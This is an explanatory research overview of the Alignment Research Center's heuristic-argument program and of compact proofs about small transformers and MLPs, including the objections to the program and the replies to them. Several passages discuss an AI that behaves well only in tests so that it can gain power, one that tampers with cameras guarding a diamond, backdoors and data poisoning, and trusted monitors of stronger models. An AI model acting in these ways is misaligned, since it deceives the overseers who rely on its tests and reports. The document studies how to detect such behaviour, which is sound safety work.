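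These weights alone can't guarantee anything about the late neuron, because it also takes input from other neurons. One of those could be an "anti-early curve detector", which cancels the early curve detector's signal whenever it appears. To prove that the late neuron responds to curves, a researcher would have to show that nothing else in the network does this. In practice, researchers consider it reasonable to assume that no such neuron exists unless someone has pointed one out.

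ARC wants to turn this informal habit into something an algorithm can apply. Christiano and colleagues describe formal heuristic arguments as an alternative to both formal verification and interpretability. Formal proofs are final and a machine can check them, but they require certainty. In interpretability, conclusions can be revised later, but a person has to understand them. A formal heuristic argument would need neither certainty nor human understanding, so it could use patterns that people don't find meaningful and ignore interactions that can't be ruled out.

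The assumption about the curve detector is reasonable for learning what the neuron usually does, but riskier for learning whether it ever fails, because a neuron that cancels the signal only in unusual images would be easy to miss.

### An estimate for the largest-number task

ARC published a first test of the idea alongside Hilton's post. In this draft, *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024), then a visitor at ARC, estimated the performance of a one-layer transformer that picks the largest of several numbers. Hilton describes it as the model from the compact-proofs paper, but Wu's network reads ten numbers instead of the four in that paper's main experiment, and no number appears twice in a sequence. Wu also measured soft accuracy, the average probability that the network gives to the correct answer, rather than the share of answers it gets right.

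Like the cubic proof, Wu's method starts by multiplying out the tables for attention, copying and the direct path. Then, for each of the 64 possible values of the largest number, it estimates the distribution across inputs of the attention scores, then of the attention weights, then of the total for each possible answer, and finally estimates the probability of the correct answer. It stores each distribution as ten numbers, the averages of ten equally likely slices, and combines two distributions by trying all 100 pairs of slices. The next table shows where the presumption of independence and simple averaging replace steps of the cubic proof.

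| Step | Cubic proof | Wu's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Handling the smaller numbers in a sequence | Tests one at a time and uses a theorem to cover mixtures | Treats their attention scores as independent |
| Handling the order of the numbers | Assumes the worst order | Averages over positions |
| Adding up the contributions to an answer | Computes the total for each case it tests | Treats the contributions as independent |
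| Scoring | Counts a case as correct only if the worst version of it is correct | Averages the probability of the correct answer |

Some of these assumptions are clearly false. The size of a number affects both how much attention it receives and which answer it supports, but Wu treats the two as independent. In a real sequence, the second-largest number gets more attention than the other distractors and supports its own, wrong answer. Ignoring this probably makes the network look slightly better than it is.

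The estimate was still close for the fully trained network, at 0.99992 against a true value of 0.99990. But a guess of 100% would have been off by only 0.0001, and the estimate put the failure rate about a fifth too low. A better test used 100 copies of the network that Wu damaged by adding random noise to every weight. On these, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more slices consistently lowered the estimate, so some of the excess may come from storing each distribution so coarsely. The match is unlikely to come from tuning, because Wu left few free choices in the method and did not use the estimator's results to decide how to adjust it.

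Wu's answer is much closer to the truth than the 91.4% that the cubic proof guarantees for ten numbers, but it is for a different score and an easier set of inputs.

Whether the computation is also shorter depends on which proof we compare it with. The computation in Wu's method grows with v²d + v² log k · b² log b, where v, k and d are the vocabulary size, sequence length and width, as before, and b is the number of slices. (Wu writes the first term as v³ because he assumes that the width grows in proportion to the vocabulary.) The cubic proof's computation grows with v³k², so Wu's method would take far less computation for a large vocabulary and a narrow network. But the computation in the sub-cubic proofs, which guarantee at most 70% accuracy for four numbers, grows with v²k² + v²d, much as it does in Wu's method.

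On a network this small, the difference in computation is hard to see. Without constant factors, the formulas give about 5 million operations for Wu's method and 26 million for a cubic proof with ten numbers, but the constants could outweigh that difference. The estimate took about three seconds on Wu's computer, and the draft doesn't include a count of its operations. The draft therefore shows that the method gives a much closer answer with about as much computation as the proofs that are faster than the cubic one, but that it uses less computation than the cubic proof only in theory.

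The draft also leaves out a comparison with sampling, which is hard to beat on networks this small. Wu found the true soft accuracy of each damaged network by running 10,000 random inputs through it, which takes very little computation. Comparison with sampling later became a standard test in the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks for researchers to explain.

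Wu's method also avoids the compounding errors that defeated the shortest proofs, because it multiplies the weight matrices exactly. It applies the presumption of independence only after that, so the experiment doesn't test whether the presumption can replace exact multiplication.

The explanation is short, since it amounts to instructions for setting up the tables and combining the results. Its main drawbacks are therefore the time estimation takes and the error that remains. Wu strongly suspects that the argument would still fail surprise accounting, ARC's test of a good explanation, which counts the coincidences an explanation relies on against it.

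Banning repeated numbers also removed some of the inputs on which small effects add up. *Using the probabilistic method to bound the performance of toy transformers* describes sequences such as 62, 62, …, 62, 63, on which networks trained for this task can fail. A single 62 gets less attention than the 63, but many copies get more in total, so the network answers 62. If adding 1 to a number multiplies its attention weight by 3.4, as in the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, nine copies of 62 would take about 72% of the attention. Such sequences are extremely rare among random inputs. Even if Wu had allowed them, ten equally likely slices are too coarse to show an event that happens once in a million inputs.

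### What has to be true

ARC's argument depends on the leftover errors being unrelated, except where someone has described a relation. This was nearly true of the one attention table for which we have a measurement, where treating the leftover errors as noise gave an estimate about 30% too low. It may be less true of larger networks, because training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the network's mistakes and can create relations between distant parts that would never arise among random numbers. Hilton therefore expects to have to build the explanation alongside training, so that it can account for how training shaped the network, including any backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off).

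The search for structure must also be thorough. Christiano and colleagues suggest a formal version of this requirement for cases where a significant revision would be very surprising. For each such estimate, there should be an argument that keeps it about the same whatever further arguments anyone adds, including misleading ones. Proving that no possible argument would change the estimate looks much like proving a lack of structure, the task that ARC wanted to avoid. In practice, confidence has to come from a long search that finds nothing more, as it does for the number of twin primes.

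Counting Sudoku grids shows how far off an estimate can be before the search is complete. A valid grid has 27 constraints, since each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain every digit once. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, treats all 27 as independent and gets an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids, which is obviously wrong because valid grids exist. Starting instead from grids whose boxes are all correct, and treating only the rows and columns as independent, gives 15,218. The true number is about 6.7 × 10^21, so the second estimate is too low by a factor of more than 10^17, but someone who didn't know the true number would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

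The estimate misses that some of the constraints are redundant. If three boxes side by side are correct and their top two rows are correct, the bottom row must be correct too, because every digit appears exactly three times in the three boxes. Dropping these redundant constraints raises the estimate to about 3 × 10^19. Counting the exact number of ways to fill three adjacent boxes correctly, and treating the six such strips as independent, gives 6.66 × 10^21, within about 0.2% of the true count. The final calculation fits on one line and needs no list of grids, which is the kind of saving ARC hopes for.

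The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is at an early stage in its search for structure in networks. The networks in *AlgZoo* have fewer than 1,500 parameters and do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC describes three of them in detail, and its researchers fully understand the smallest but not the largest.

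## The case that the cost moves instead of disappearing

The *AlgZoo* networks are convenient to study because researchers know the exact rule for the right answer and the exact formula that generates the inputs, so a complete explanation is at least possible. Language models also depend on facts about the world that they learned from text, and David Matolcsi's objections to ARC's plan start from those facts.

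Matolcsi joined ARC in October 2023 and soon volunteered to write public accounts of its research. He kept putting it off because he could never describe the plan in a way that satisfied Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood it best. After leaving, he wrote three posts about the obstacles to the plan. He gives its ambitious version roughly a 0% chance of working, while his former colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20%. ARC's own blog recommends the posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

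In the plan as Matolcsi knew it, ARC would write a loss function, a formula that scores how good an explanation is, and run an automated search for better-scoring explanations while the network trains. The search would get a fixed share of the training compute, small enough for a developer to accept. By the time it used up that share, it should have found an explanation that covers every part of the network's behavior that could hide something dangerous. Matolcsi doesn't think anyone knows how to write such a formula.

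### Facts with no shorter explanation

If you type "Barack" into GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, it continues with "Obama". A full account of why would include the 2008 election and the history behind it, but the network contains only the pattern that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in its training text. Matolcsi calls this an empirical regularity, a pattern in the data that an explanation has to take as given.

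The regularities in what a network has learned limit how short its explanation can be. One rule can replace a long list of sums, but an explanation of a network that has memorized ten million unrelated facts needs ten million entries. The network's weights have to store the same facts, which is one reason to expect the explanation and the network to be similar in size.

Matolcsi worries more about which patterns an explanation may take as given. Suppose testers find that a network behaves well on every prompt that asks it to. If the explanation can take this pattern as given, as it does Barack Obama, it is one line long, takes no time to use and agrees with every test. But it is worthless, because a network that behaves well only during tests would produce the same pattern. Taking good behavior as given means assuming that the network will behave on untested prompts as it did on tested ones.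 Sampling relies on the same assumption, and ARC wants to avoid it.

There must therefore be a line between "Obama follows Barack" and "the network behaves well when asked", and Matolcsi knew of no principled place to draw it. ARC hoped to avoid drawing a line by making the formula account for how important each thing is to explain.

### Spending a limited budget

Matolcsi calls this weighing "capacity allocation" and considers it crucial for explaining anything interesting. The search could explain too much. Suppose a network uses the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but contains nothing that connects them. By most standards, an explanation is better if it derives both facts from gravity. A formula that rewards this would lead the search to rediscover Newton's physics, which the network never learned. This could take far more computation than training did, and the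 budget might run out before the search reached anything dangerous.

ARC answered that an explanation needs to cover only as much as the network "knows". Matolcsi never found out how to make this precise. He thinks the phrase is meaningless for the tiny networks ARC was trying to explain at the time, which find the second-largest number in a list.

The search could also explain too little if the formula scores explanations by how much of the network's performance they account for. Suppose each of the ten million memorized facts decides the answer on one input in ten million, the budget covers a million of them, and the network gives a harmful response to one input in a billion. Each fact then accounts for a hundred times as much of the network's behavior as the harmful response does. The search would use its whole budget on memorized facts, leaving nine million of them and the harmful response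 unexplained.

Deception is an even harder case. In Matolcsi's example, an AI aims to gain power and concludes that behaving well in tests will help. The search should break "behaves well in tests" down into those two claims. But the short description and the longer one predict the same behavior on the test inputs, so performance does not steer the search toward the longer one.

A defender of the plan replied in the comments that training already solves a similar problem. A network has too few weights to memorize separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, so gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce errors) finds a general rule for falling fruit but memorizes the names of presidents. Nobody specifies which facts to memorize. With the right formula, the search for an explanation might take as given only the facts that the network memorized. Deception wouldn't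 be one of them, because the network works it out from other things.

Matolcsi answered that he isn't very surprised that training allocates capacity well, since it favors simple accounts that fit the data. Searching for explanations is harder. The search must reliably explain deception, which doesn't improve performance or simplify the description, without using capacity on the many other details that don't either. The analogy with training doesn't help here, because performance guides training.

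ARC's other idea was to search directly for the causes of harm, however little they matter to performance. This would require a catastrophe detector, such as a weaker but trusted model that examines a stronger model's actions but is too slow to check every one in real use. Researchers could treat the network and the detector as one computation and ask why it so rarely reports a catastrophe. Matolcsi agrees that this might make allocation easier in theory, but says ARC had no method for tracing the detector's output back to the relevant parts of the network.

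### Behavior that depends on the outside world

A network's success depends partly on things outside it. An AI that solves problems by running Python code succeeds partly because the Python interpreter works, and an AI that searches the web depends on what is there. The weights can't contain all of this. ARC concluded that the explanation should contain as much about the outside world as the network does. Matolcsi couldn't see how this fits with ARC's other aim, which was to explain why the AI actually succeeds rather than why it would expect to.

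People often explain events by citing someone's goals. We expect food in the shops tomorrow because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job, even if we know nothing about the suppliers. An explanation of an AI's behavior will need some steps like this, especially if the AI hires people or builds other AIs. But if an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the explanation says only that the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond, the explanation fits an AI that tampers with the cameras as well as one that protects the diamond. Matolcsi never learned how much ARC would allow explanations to rely on goals in this way.

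Matolcsi also doubts that the search can fit into the way developers train models. Most of the computation in training goes into predicting the next word of ordinary text, so the search would have to start there and produce an explanation general enough to adapt to any later behavior. A developer might also skip this stage and continue training a model it built years earlier. As he understood it, ARC thought this could be fatal to the plan and might have to ask the developer to start from scratch.

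### What ARC's side conceded in 2025

Hilton agreed that explaining everything in a network is a daunting goal. The objections that worried him most were empirical regularities, false alarms when detecting unusual behavior, and the risk that very small estimates would be indistinguishable from noise. If an estimate has a typical error of one in a million, for example, we can't use it to determine whether a catastrophe happens once in a billion inputs or never.

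At first, Hilton defended a narrower goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. He thought it would probably be useful even if the larger plan failed. Matolcsi replied that even this framework would have to deal with empirical regularities to work for arbitrary networks. After discussing this with others, Hilton agreed that Matolcsi was basically right, because any realistic model that might be misaligned will have learned from real data.

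They had found only one possible exception. If a second network generates the inputs from random numbers, and a third determines what counts as a catastrophe, then the probability of a catastrophe has an exact mathematical definition. Hilton didn't find this case compelling, because the network under study would still have learned from real data, its empirical regularities might matter anyway, and the formal setting would limit how useful the result was. Another comment in the thread pointed out that the network generating the inputs must itself have learned from real data, which would raise the same problem. Hilton still thought it easier to work out formal explanations before dealing with real data, though he now saw some value in working on both at once.

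Soon afterwards, in *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi described explaining the plan to friends, who kept asking "Isn't this clearly impossible?" and within minutes raised questions he couldn't answer. An ARC colleague disagreed that the plan was so easy to dismiss, and said that one would have to examine the finer details of the debate to tell whether the obstacles were insurmountable. Matolcsi admitted that he couldn't tell whether he had failed to understand sound arguments or ARC was deluding itself. That weakens his 0% estimate, because much of his case is that he never got an answer he could repeat, which doesn't show that no answer exists.

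He also called Wu and Hilton's paper on rare outputs a negative result for ARC, though not a conclusive one, because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. This has little bearing on his main objection, since that method didn't search for an explanation and so had no capacity to allocate. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an earlier overview of the plan, had complained that the plan relies mostly on heuristic explanations but supports them with only loose analogies.

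### One explanation for the whole network

In 2026, a researcher who had recently returned to ARC replied at length to Matolcsi's post. This was almost certainly Christiano, who announced his return as executive director in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He says that the plan has become much more concrete and that explaining a network no longer seems to require capacity allocation.

In 2025, ARC still expected to accept some facts about pure computation as brute regularities, without explanation, such as the chess rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. Christiano now calls that scary, because someone who accepts the queen's value this way could accept a model's honesty the same way. ARC's new position is that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation, and that brute facts can come only from data whose source is unknown. So an estimator should be able to predict how much losing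 its queen hurts a chess network's chances against a particular opponent, and do it more accurately than someone who plays out many games. If ARC can't achieve this, it won't be able to attribute the failure to empirical regularities.

The 2025 version of the plan was to find an explanation of a chosen behavior. The new version is to build a single explanation π of the whole network during training and use it for any question about it. If the weights are random, π can be empty, because the estimator's default assumptions should already be accurate. If training has given the network a lot of structure, ARC hopes for a π about as large as the network. π leaves out the many unstructured details of the network's behavior, and the estimator computes them only as far as its computing budget m allows.

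This answers the worry about trivia, because π is meant to capture all the structure that training put into the weights, whether or not it helps performance. In the invented network, π would have entries for the harmful response and for all ten million facts. But the search must now find all of that structure, not just the most important part. Christiano accepts that the change makes the plan much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps.

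The estimator needs extra advice to answer very specific questions. If someone searches a billion questions about a network for the one where the estimator does worst, chance alone would make the error on that question about six times the typical size. Specifying one question in a billion takes 30 bits, and Christiano allows that a question of n bits may need another n bits of advice. A question about one particular ten-token prompt takes about 156 bits if the vocabulary has 48,262 tokens. Advice for a billion such questions would add only about 1% to an explanation with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each. The advice therefore adds very little length, but someone still has to find it.

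Christiano also has an answer to the problem of "the network always behaves well when asked". A network's behavior depends on its weights and its inputs. To treat good behavior as a brute fact about the data, we would have to suppose that the data contains only prompts on which this particular network behaves well. Stating that fact requires describing the network, so it is about as complicated as the network itself. "Obama follows Barack" takes up only a tiny part of the weights. A method that favors simple facts would therefore accept the fact about Obama but have to derive the good behavior. This deals with the loophole as Matolcsi described it, provided that the method can learn simple facts about the data separately from what the network does with them.

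The reply limits how long an explanation can be, but the explanation is still at least as long as the network. Any detail it leaves out either adds to the estimation time or remains as residual error.

Making an explanation shorter can make it slower to use. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with the random numbers used in training, can reproduce the weights of AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. This explanation is very short, but using it means repeating the whole training run. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, giving his own views, suggests that advice could be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. He calls much of his thinking on this part of the plan half-baked, since ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial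 case, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

### What is left over: real-world data

Christiano accepts that capacity allocation, or deciding which facts to learn, remains a problem for data. An explanation of why an AI is accurate must include facts about the AI's surroundings, such as that a calculator gives correct results. ARC would learn these facts by training a model to make predictions, as in ordinary machine learning, and then take them as given when deriving the network's behavior. Christiano proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the network's loss (its error score), because this should include everything the network could have learned by reducing that loss.

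ARC can use samples to learn about the data as long as it analyzes the network mechanistically, although this may look like a return to the method it rejects. *A Mike's-Eye View* argues that we have to count how often people ask for homework help and how often they ask for relationship advice, because we can't deduce this from any weights. Training has optimized a network to look good to its developers, possibly by deceiving them, but nobody has optimized the world's data in the same way, except in data poisoning, where an attacker plants examples in the training data.

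His example is an input that follows a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown average. The usual way to estimate a network's mean output from T samples is to run all of them through the network. You can instead use them to estimate the curve's average, then calculate the network's mean output over the whole curve. The expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T either way, but the second method's is smaller. This advantage depends on knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve, and nobody has a comparably simple description of the text that people send to a chatbot. He says that ARC has spent very little time on real data, though he now considers it a series of well-defined technical questions.

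Other objections remain after the reply. Christiano agrees that if an AI builds another AI, ARC's methods don't guarantee that the new one is aligned. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he puts real-world data in "phase 2" of the project. He says that ARC doesn't yet have a complete account of how to ask about something that nobody can define precisely, such as whether the diamond is really there. He gives a less than 50% chance that explanations are not much harder to find than the behaviors they explain, and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

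Matolcsi told Christiano that he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond, so he hasn't assessed the new version. In his original post, he wrote that he would be extremely impressed and surprised by one method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. ARC has a detailed account of the smallest *AlgZoo* network, but Christiano has a stricter standard for what counts as an explanation, and writes that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks.

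## The case for keeping proofs

Jason Gross, lead author on the compact-proofs paper, also judges explanations by a strict standard, which he can already apply to small networks. He asks how short a proof an explanation makes possible and how tight a bound that proof gives. During his PhD, Gross worked on the team that verified the code behind encrypted web connections, and he helps develop Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. In March 2025 he told Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that he had started out wanting proofs about networks for their own sake, but they were so hard to get that he now mainly uses them to measure how well people understand a network.

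### What a proof protects against

Unlike a heuristic estimate, a proven bound can't be invalidated by an unnoticed relation, because the prover has already allowed for every relation that hasn't been ruled out. In the example with a thousand small errors, the prover allowed for a total of 10 from the start, so the bound still holds if all the signs turn out to agree.

Gross illustrates the strength of proof with a web browser. If you prove that the browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button, you have also proved that no attacker can run arbitrary code in it, because such an attacker could print a document. Showing only that unwanted printing is very rare doesn't rule out the attacker.

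This argument works only for proofs that something never happens. Existing compact proofs are about averages, and an average of 95% still allows many failures that an attacker could exploit. Gross replies that a prover can reweight the groups of inputs so that only the dangerous cases count, though the bounds might then be much worse.

### A grade that is hard to cheat

Gross also wants a target that a powerful optimizer can't reach by cheating. OpenAI once used one GPT model to label the neurons in another, and it is hard to know how much to trust the labels. If the model had instead proved a bound on the other network's performance, anyone could grade its understanding by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound.

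*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), a later compact-proofs paper that Gross co-wrote, describes what makes this grade reliable. As in the first compact proofs, a program returns a bound that provably never exceeds the true accuracy. Here the program also receives someone's interpretation of the weights, and the guarantee must hold whatever that interpretation claims. An interpreter therefore can't get a high bound just by writing down a high accuracy, and a false interpretation can only lower the bound.

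Tests other than proof are easier to satisfy. In causal scrubbing, researchers randomize everything that an explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the network still behaves as before. Gross points out that the whole network passes perfectly when offered as its own explanation. Counting the parts of an explanation doesn't solve this, because someone could define a single part that runs the whole network. "It computes the maximum" is a short, accurate description of a network that always picks the largest number, but it leaves out how the network does this, so a prover would still have to run the network on every input.

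Gross admits that nearly all interpretability work does badly by this standard, partly because researchers have other goals. They rarely try to rule out interference, as in Hilton's example of the curve detectors. Gross compares this to explaining how a person grows without listing every poison or showing that nothing in the body acts like one.

Proof length and tightness together come close to a formula for scoring explanations, which Matolcsi thought nobody knew how to write. But a bound on average performance has the weakness he described, because it rewards searches that explain common behavior before rare harmful behavior.

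### A nonlinear layer as an integral

The networks in the first compact proofs had no MLP layers, and Gross has since concluded that nonlinear layers are the hardest parts of a network to compress. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analyzed a nonlinear layer in networks that add two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, so that 40 plus 30 gives 11. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and each gets all 3,481 possible sums right. The attention part averages the two inputs, and the nonlinear layer, which has 512 neurons, does the rest of the computation.

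Earlier researchers had worked out the network's general method. The network places each number on a circle. The average of two points on the circle lies in the direction halfway between them, so the network has to double that angle to find the direction of the sum. It does this on several circles at once, each with its own frequency k, which is how fast the point moves around the circle as the number increases. The researchers knew that the neurons double the angle because they had run them on every input, but they didn't know how the neurons do it.

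Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own angle φ on the input side and almost exactly twice that angle on the output side. When the inputs are a and b, the neuron's contribution to the score of answer c is roughly

ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ),

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With infinitely many neurons spread evenly around the circle, the sum of these contributions would be an integral over φ. Its exact value is ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. A real network has only about 128 neurons per circle, so it approximates the integral, much as a student estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle.

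This account makes a short proof possible. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, so within a rectangle the curve can't differ from its height at the sampled point by more than twice the distance from that point. A prover can add up these worst cases in one pass over the neurons, and the result holds for every a, b and c. The number of steps grows only with the sum of the number of neurons and the number of inputs, rather than with their product as in the brute-force method.

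The bound is loose. On the four circles of the most closely studied network, the proven upper bound on the error ranges from 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, while the true error ranges from 3% to 5%. Of the 151 networks, 100 matched the account closely enough for the researchers to repeat the calculation. On 82% of the 358 circles in those networks, the true errors were all small, and the median bound was about half the error from assuming that the integral is zero.

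Part of the looseness comes from assuming that all the rectangles err in the same direction. Errors in neighboring regions partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this with little computation. A heuristic estimate that assumed equal rectangles placed at random around the circle would give a typical error of roughly 30%, by the usual formula for random sampling. That is closer than the proof's bound, but the true error is at least six times smaller, so the rectangles probably balance one another in some way that nobody has described. Gross cites this case when he says that whenever he gets stuck on shortening a proof, he finds something he hasn't understood.

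Another leftover, each neuron's weak response to frequencies other than its main one, did turn out to have a pattern. The method above gives almost no signal when the two numbers are on opposite sides of a circle, because their average is then close to the center. Yet the network's scores hardly show this weakness. In about 84% of neurons, the second-strongest frequency is double the main one, and its angle makes it add to the right answer's score for just those pairs. Yip and colleagues' proof covers only the main part of what the neurons compute. They haven't yet included this effect in a bound or bounded the whole network's output.

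### Two rival explanations of one network

The second set of proofs settles a disagreement about how a network combines two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that has the same effect. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 inputs. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded instead that each neuron sorts the rearrangements into classes and treats all members of a class alike.

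Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this pair of inconsistent explanations to argue that interpretability lacks an agreed way to choose between explanations. They consider compact proofs promising because these account for many of the qualities of a good explanation. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation proofs, so their endorsement isn't independent.

Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors that the rearrangements shuffle among themselves. In the simplest case there are five, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and the network has neurons for every pair of them. If a network followed this pattern exactly, the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one would be the same for every input, so one run would be enough to check all 14,400.

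The proof builds this ideal network from the interpretation and calculates its margin. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones, and counts an input as correct if the margin exceeds that bound. Across 100 trained networks, it proved an average accuracy of 50.4% and took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The saving should grow for larger groups, because the computation grows with the square of the number of elements instead of the cube.

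The average of 50.4% combines nearly 100% for about half the networks with 0% for most of the rest. On inspection, 45 of the networks did not fit the explanation, for example because they had no neurons for some pairs of vectors. The average for the other 55 was 91.7%. The researchers say they discovered the 45 exceptions by trying and failing to prove a useful bound. The standard alternative to a proof is to alter parts of a network and see whether its behavior changes as the explanation predicts. In this case, that method had given results in the expected direction even on a network that the class explanation couldn't fit.

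Here, better understanding removed an error term. The class explanation leaves many weights free to take different values, and a proof based on it has to assume the worst case for all of them. The resulting error bound exceeded the margin in every network, so the proven accuracy was always 0%. The new explanation relates those weights to each other, and what it leaves unexplained is small enough to bound. Gross says that essentially all the computation in such a proof still goes into bounding the gap between the ideal network and the real one. This network has only one hidden layer, so small errors have little chance to compound.

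The 0% also shows a limit of the grade. Wu and colleagues say that a poor bound isn't strong evidence against an explanation, since the class explanation was partly right and still scored 0%. Someone has to turn an informal explanation into a proof, and may do it in a way that loosens the bound. So a correct explanation can get a bad grade, although an interpreter can't raise the grade by cheating.

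### From small tasks to large models

All these successes are on small algorithmic tasks, and Filan told Gross that he wasn't worried about networks that multiply group elements. Gross answered that the tedious part of the work, bounding how much two sets of matrices can differ in their effects, had carried over unchanged from the largest-number task to both later papers. He also expects language models to have a looser version of the symmetry in these tasks. For example, a model probably treats two capitalizations of the same word almost identically, so a prover could combine the two cases.

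In early 2025 Gross was advising a project that applies the approach to small language models. It uses a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes a model's internal state at all layers as a combination of a few features from a long list. The prover first assumes that this description is perfect and then bounds the error, mainly by checking how strongly each pair of features interacts. The number of runs through the model then depends on the number of feature pairs instead of the size of the dataset. Gross said that the resulting bounds would almost certainly be vacuous, but he planned to use the size of the interactions to find what the crosscoder misses. During the interview, he and Filan tried to work out whether the method takes less computation than brute force, and Gross conceded that it might not.

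For ordinary large models, he doesn't expect non-vacuous proofs more compact than running the model on every input, with a few nearly identical inputs merged. He sees no fundamental obstacle to compact proofs if developers are willing to change the model, which might be worthwhile where the stakes are very high. They could train away noise that does nothing, but noise from parts that do useful work elsewhere is harder to remove. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, but checking this means comparing every pair. If the network used directions chosen by a rule, one argument could cover them all, though the proof would then be about the altered network.

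Filan also asked how a bound on average performance would help with a model that behaves catastrophically on some rare future input. Gross suggested proving that a second model would judge the first model's output safe for all inputs up to some length. He argued that the second model needn't be very trustworthy, because a compact enough proof would show why the outputs look safe, and people could check whether that reason is good. Filan replied that such a proof would be so powerful that he was now more pessimistic about getting one, and Gross agreed that the added pessimism was warranted.

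Where people need guarantees, Gross would rather have an AI write ordinary code for the critical task and prove things about the code, which is much simpler than the AI that wrote it.

### Proofs written by AI

This plan depends on AI systems that can write formal proofs. When Gross spoke to Filan, AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, had reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, another proof assistant. Proofs about software are longer than Olympiad proofs but need less ingenuity, and Gross thought the best models of early 2025 were nearly good enough to write them. A proof about a program typically has 10 to 100 times as many lines as the program. For an operating system such as Linux, which has about 30 million lines of code, that is too much for people to write, but a developer could pay for the computation needed for AI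 to write it.

Better proof-writing makes proofs easier to find, though Gross doesn't count the work of finding a proof in its length. It could also shorten the proofs we have, since an AI might find a quick way to check the copying table in the largest-number network, where people found none. But every true bound has a shortest proof, and no prover can write a shorter one. If a proof can use only as much computation as a single run through the network, Gross thinks the best a prover can do is run one input and conclude that the network gets at least that one right. If the leftovers in a large network have no pattern, the shortest useful proof might be nearly as long as brute force.

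Filan worried that he would read such a proof and feel he had learned nothing. Gross replied that a compact proof would at least show that a short explanation exists, and that the remaining work would be to translate that explanation into terms a person can follow.

### Proving part and estimating the rest

Gross would use heuristic arguments for what he can't prove. He thinks a researcher could prove things about the structured parts of a network and treat the rest as random by default. He says this is his own view, not ARC's.

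The result would combine a proof with an estimate. The proof would show that the network's accuracy is at least b if the leftover's effect stays below some limit, and the estimate would be that the effect does stay below it. This wouldn't be a performance bound, because if the estimate is wrong, nothing follows about the network's accuracy. But the proof would show how wrong the estimate can be before the conclusion fails.

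In the attention table of the largest-number network, increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7. The leftover's largest effect is 1.85, and treating the leftover as noise gives an estimate of 1.31. If someone proves a bound that holds as long as the effect is at most 7, the true effect could be five times the estimate and the bound would still hold. Combining a proof with a heuristic estimate in this way is therefore most useful where the understood part of a network has a wide margin. It doesn't protect against a single large entry that someone has planted in the leftover, because treating the leftover as noise assumes there isn't one.

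Filan suggested a safer way to deal with the leftover, which is to calculate only a random sample of the entries in the matrix product. This requires no assumption about the weights, because the randomness comes from the person checking. If 50 randomly chosen entries of the 4,096 in the attention table are all small, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the entries are large, which still allows for about 240 large ones. Gross liked the idea and had been looking for someone to work on it. But he thought the results could be difficult to combine, because several paths through a network share the same matrices, so the checks on different paths may not be independent.

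| Treatment of the leftover | What the combined result guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case limit | Accuracy of at least b | The bound may be vacuous |
| Random spot checks | Accuracy of at least b, with a known chance of error, if a few large entries can't do much harm | The checks may miss the entries that matter |
| Presumption of independence | Accuracy of at least b, if the leftover behaves like noise | An unnoticed relation, with no known probability |

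Multiplying out a few matrices is feasible in a large model, so these shortcuts may be unnecessary for a single attention table. Gross says the difficulty begins when nonlinear layers come between the matrices. The prover then has to consider all the ways the nonlinearities could interact, which amounts to running the model on every input.

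## Whether unexplained errors average out: results on random networks

ARC's best evidence is for this case, in which nonlinear layers come between the weight matrices. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published a way to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights, as it has before training. Such a network has no structure to describe, so the explanation can be empty and no search is needed, which leaves only estimation time and residual error to consider. This is also the easiest test for the presumption of independence, because training has had no chance to make the remaining errors correlated.

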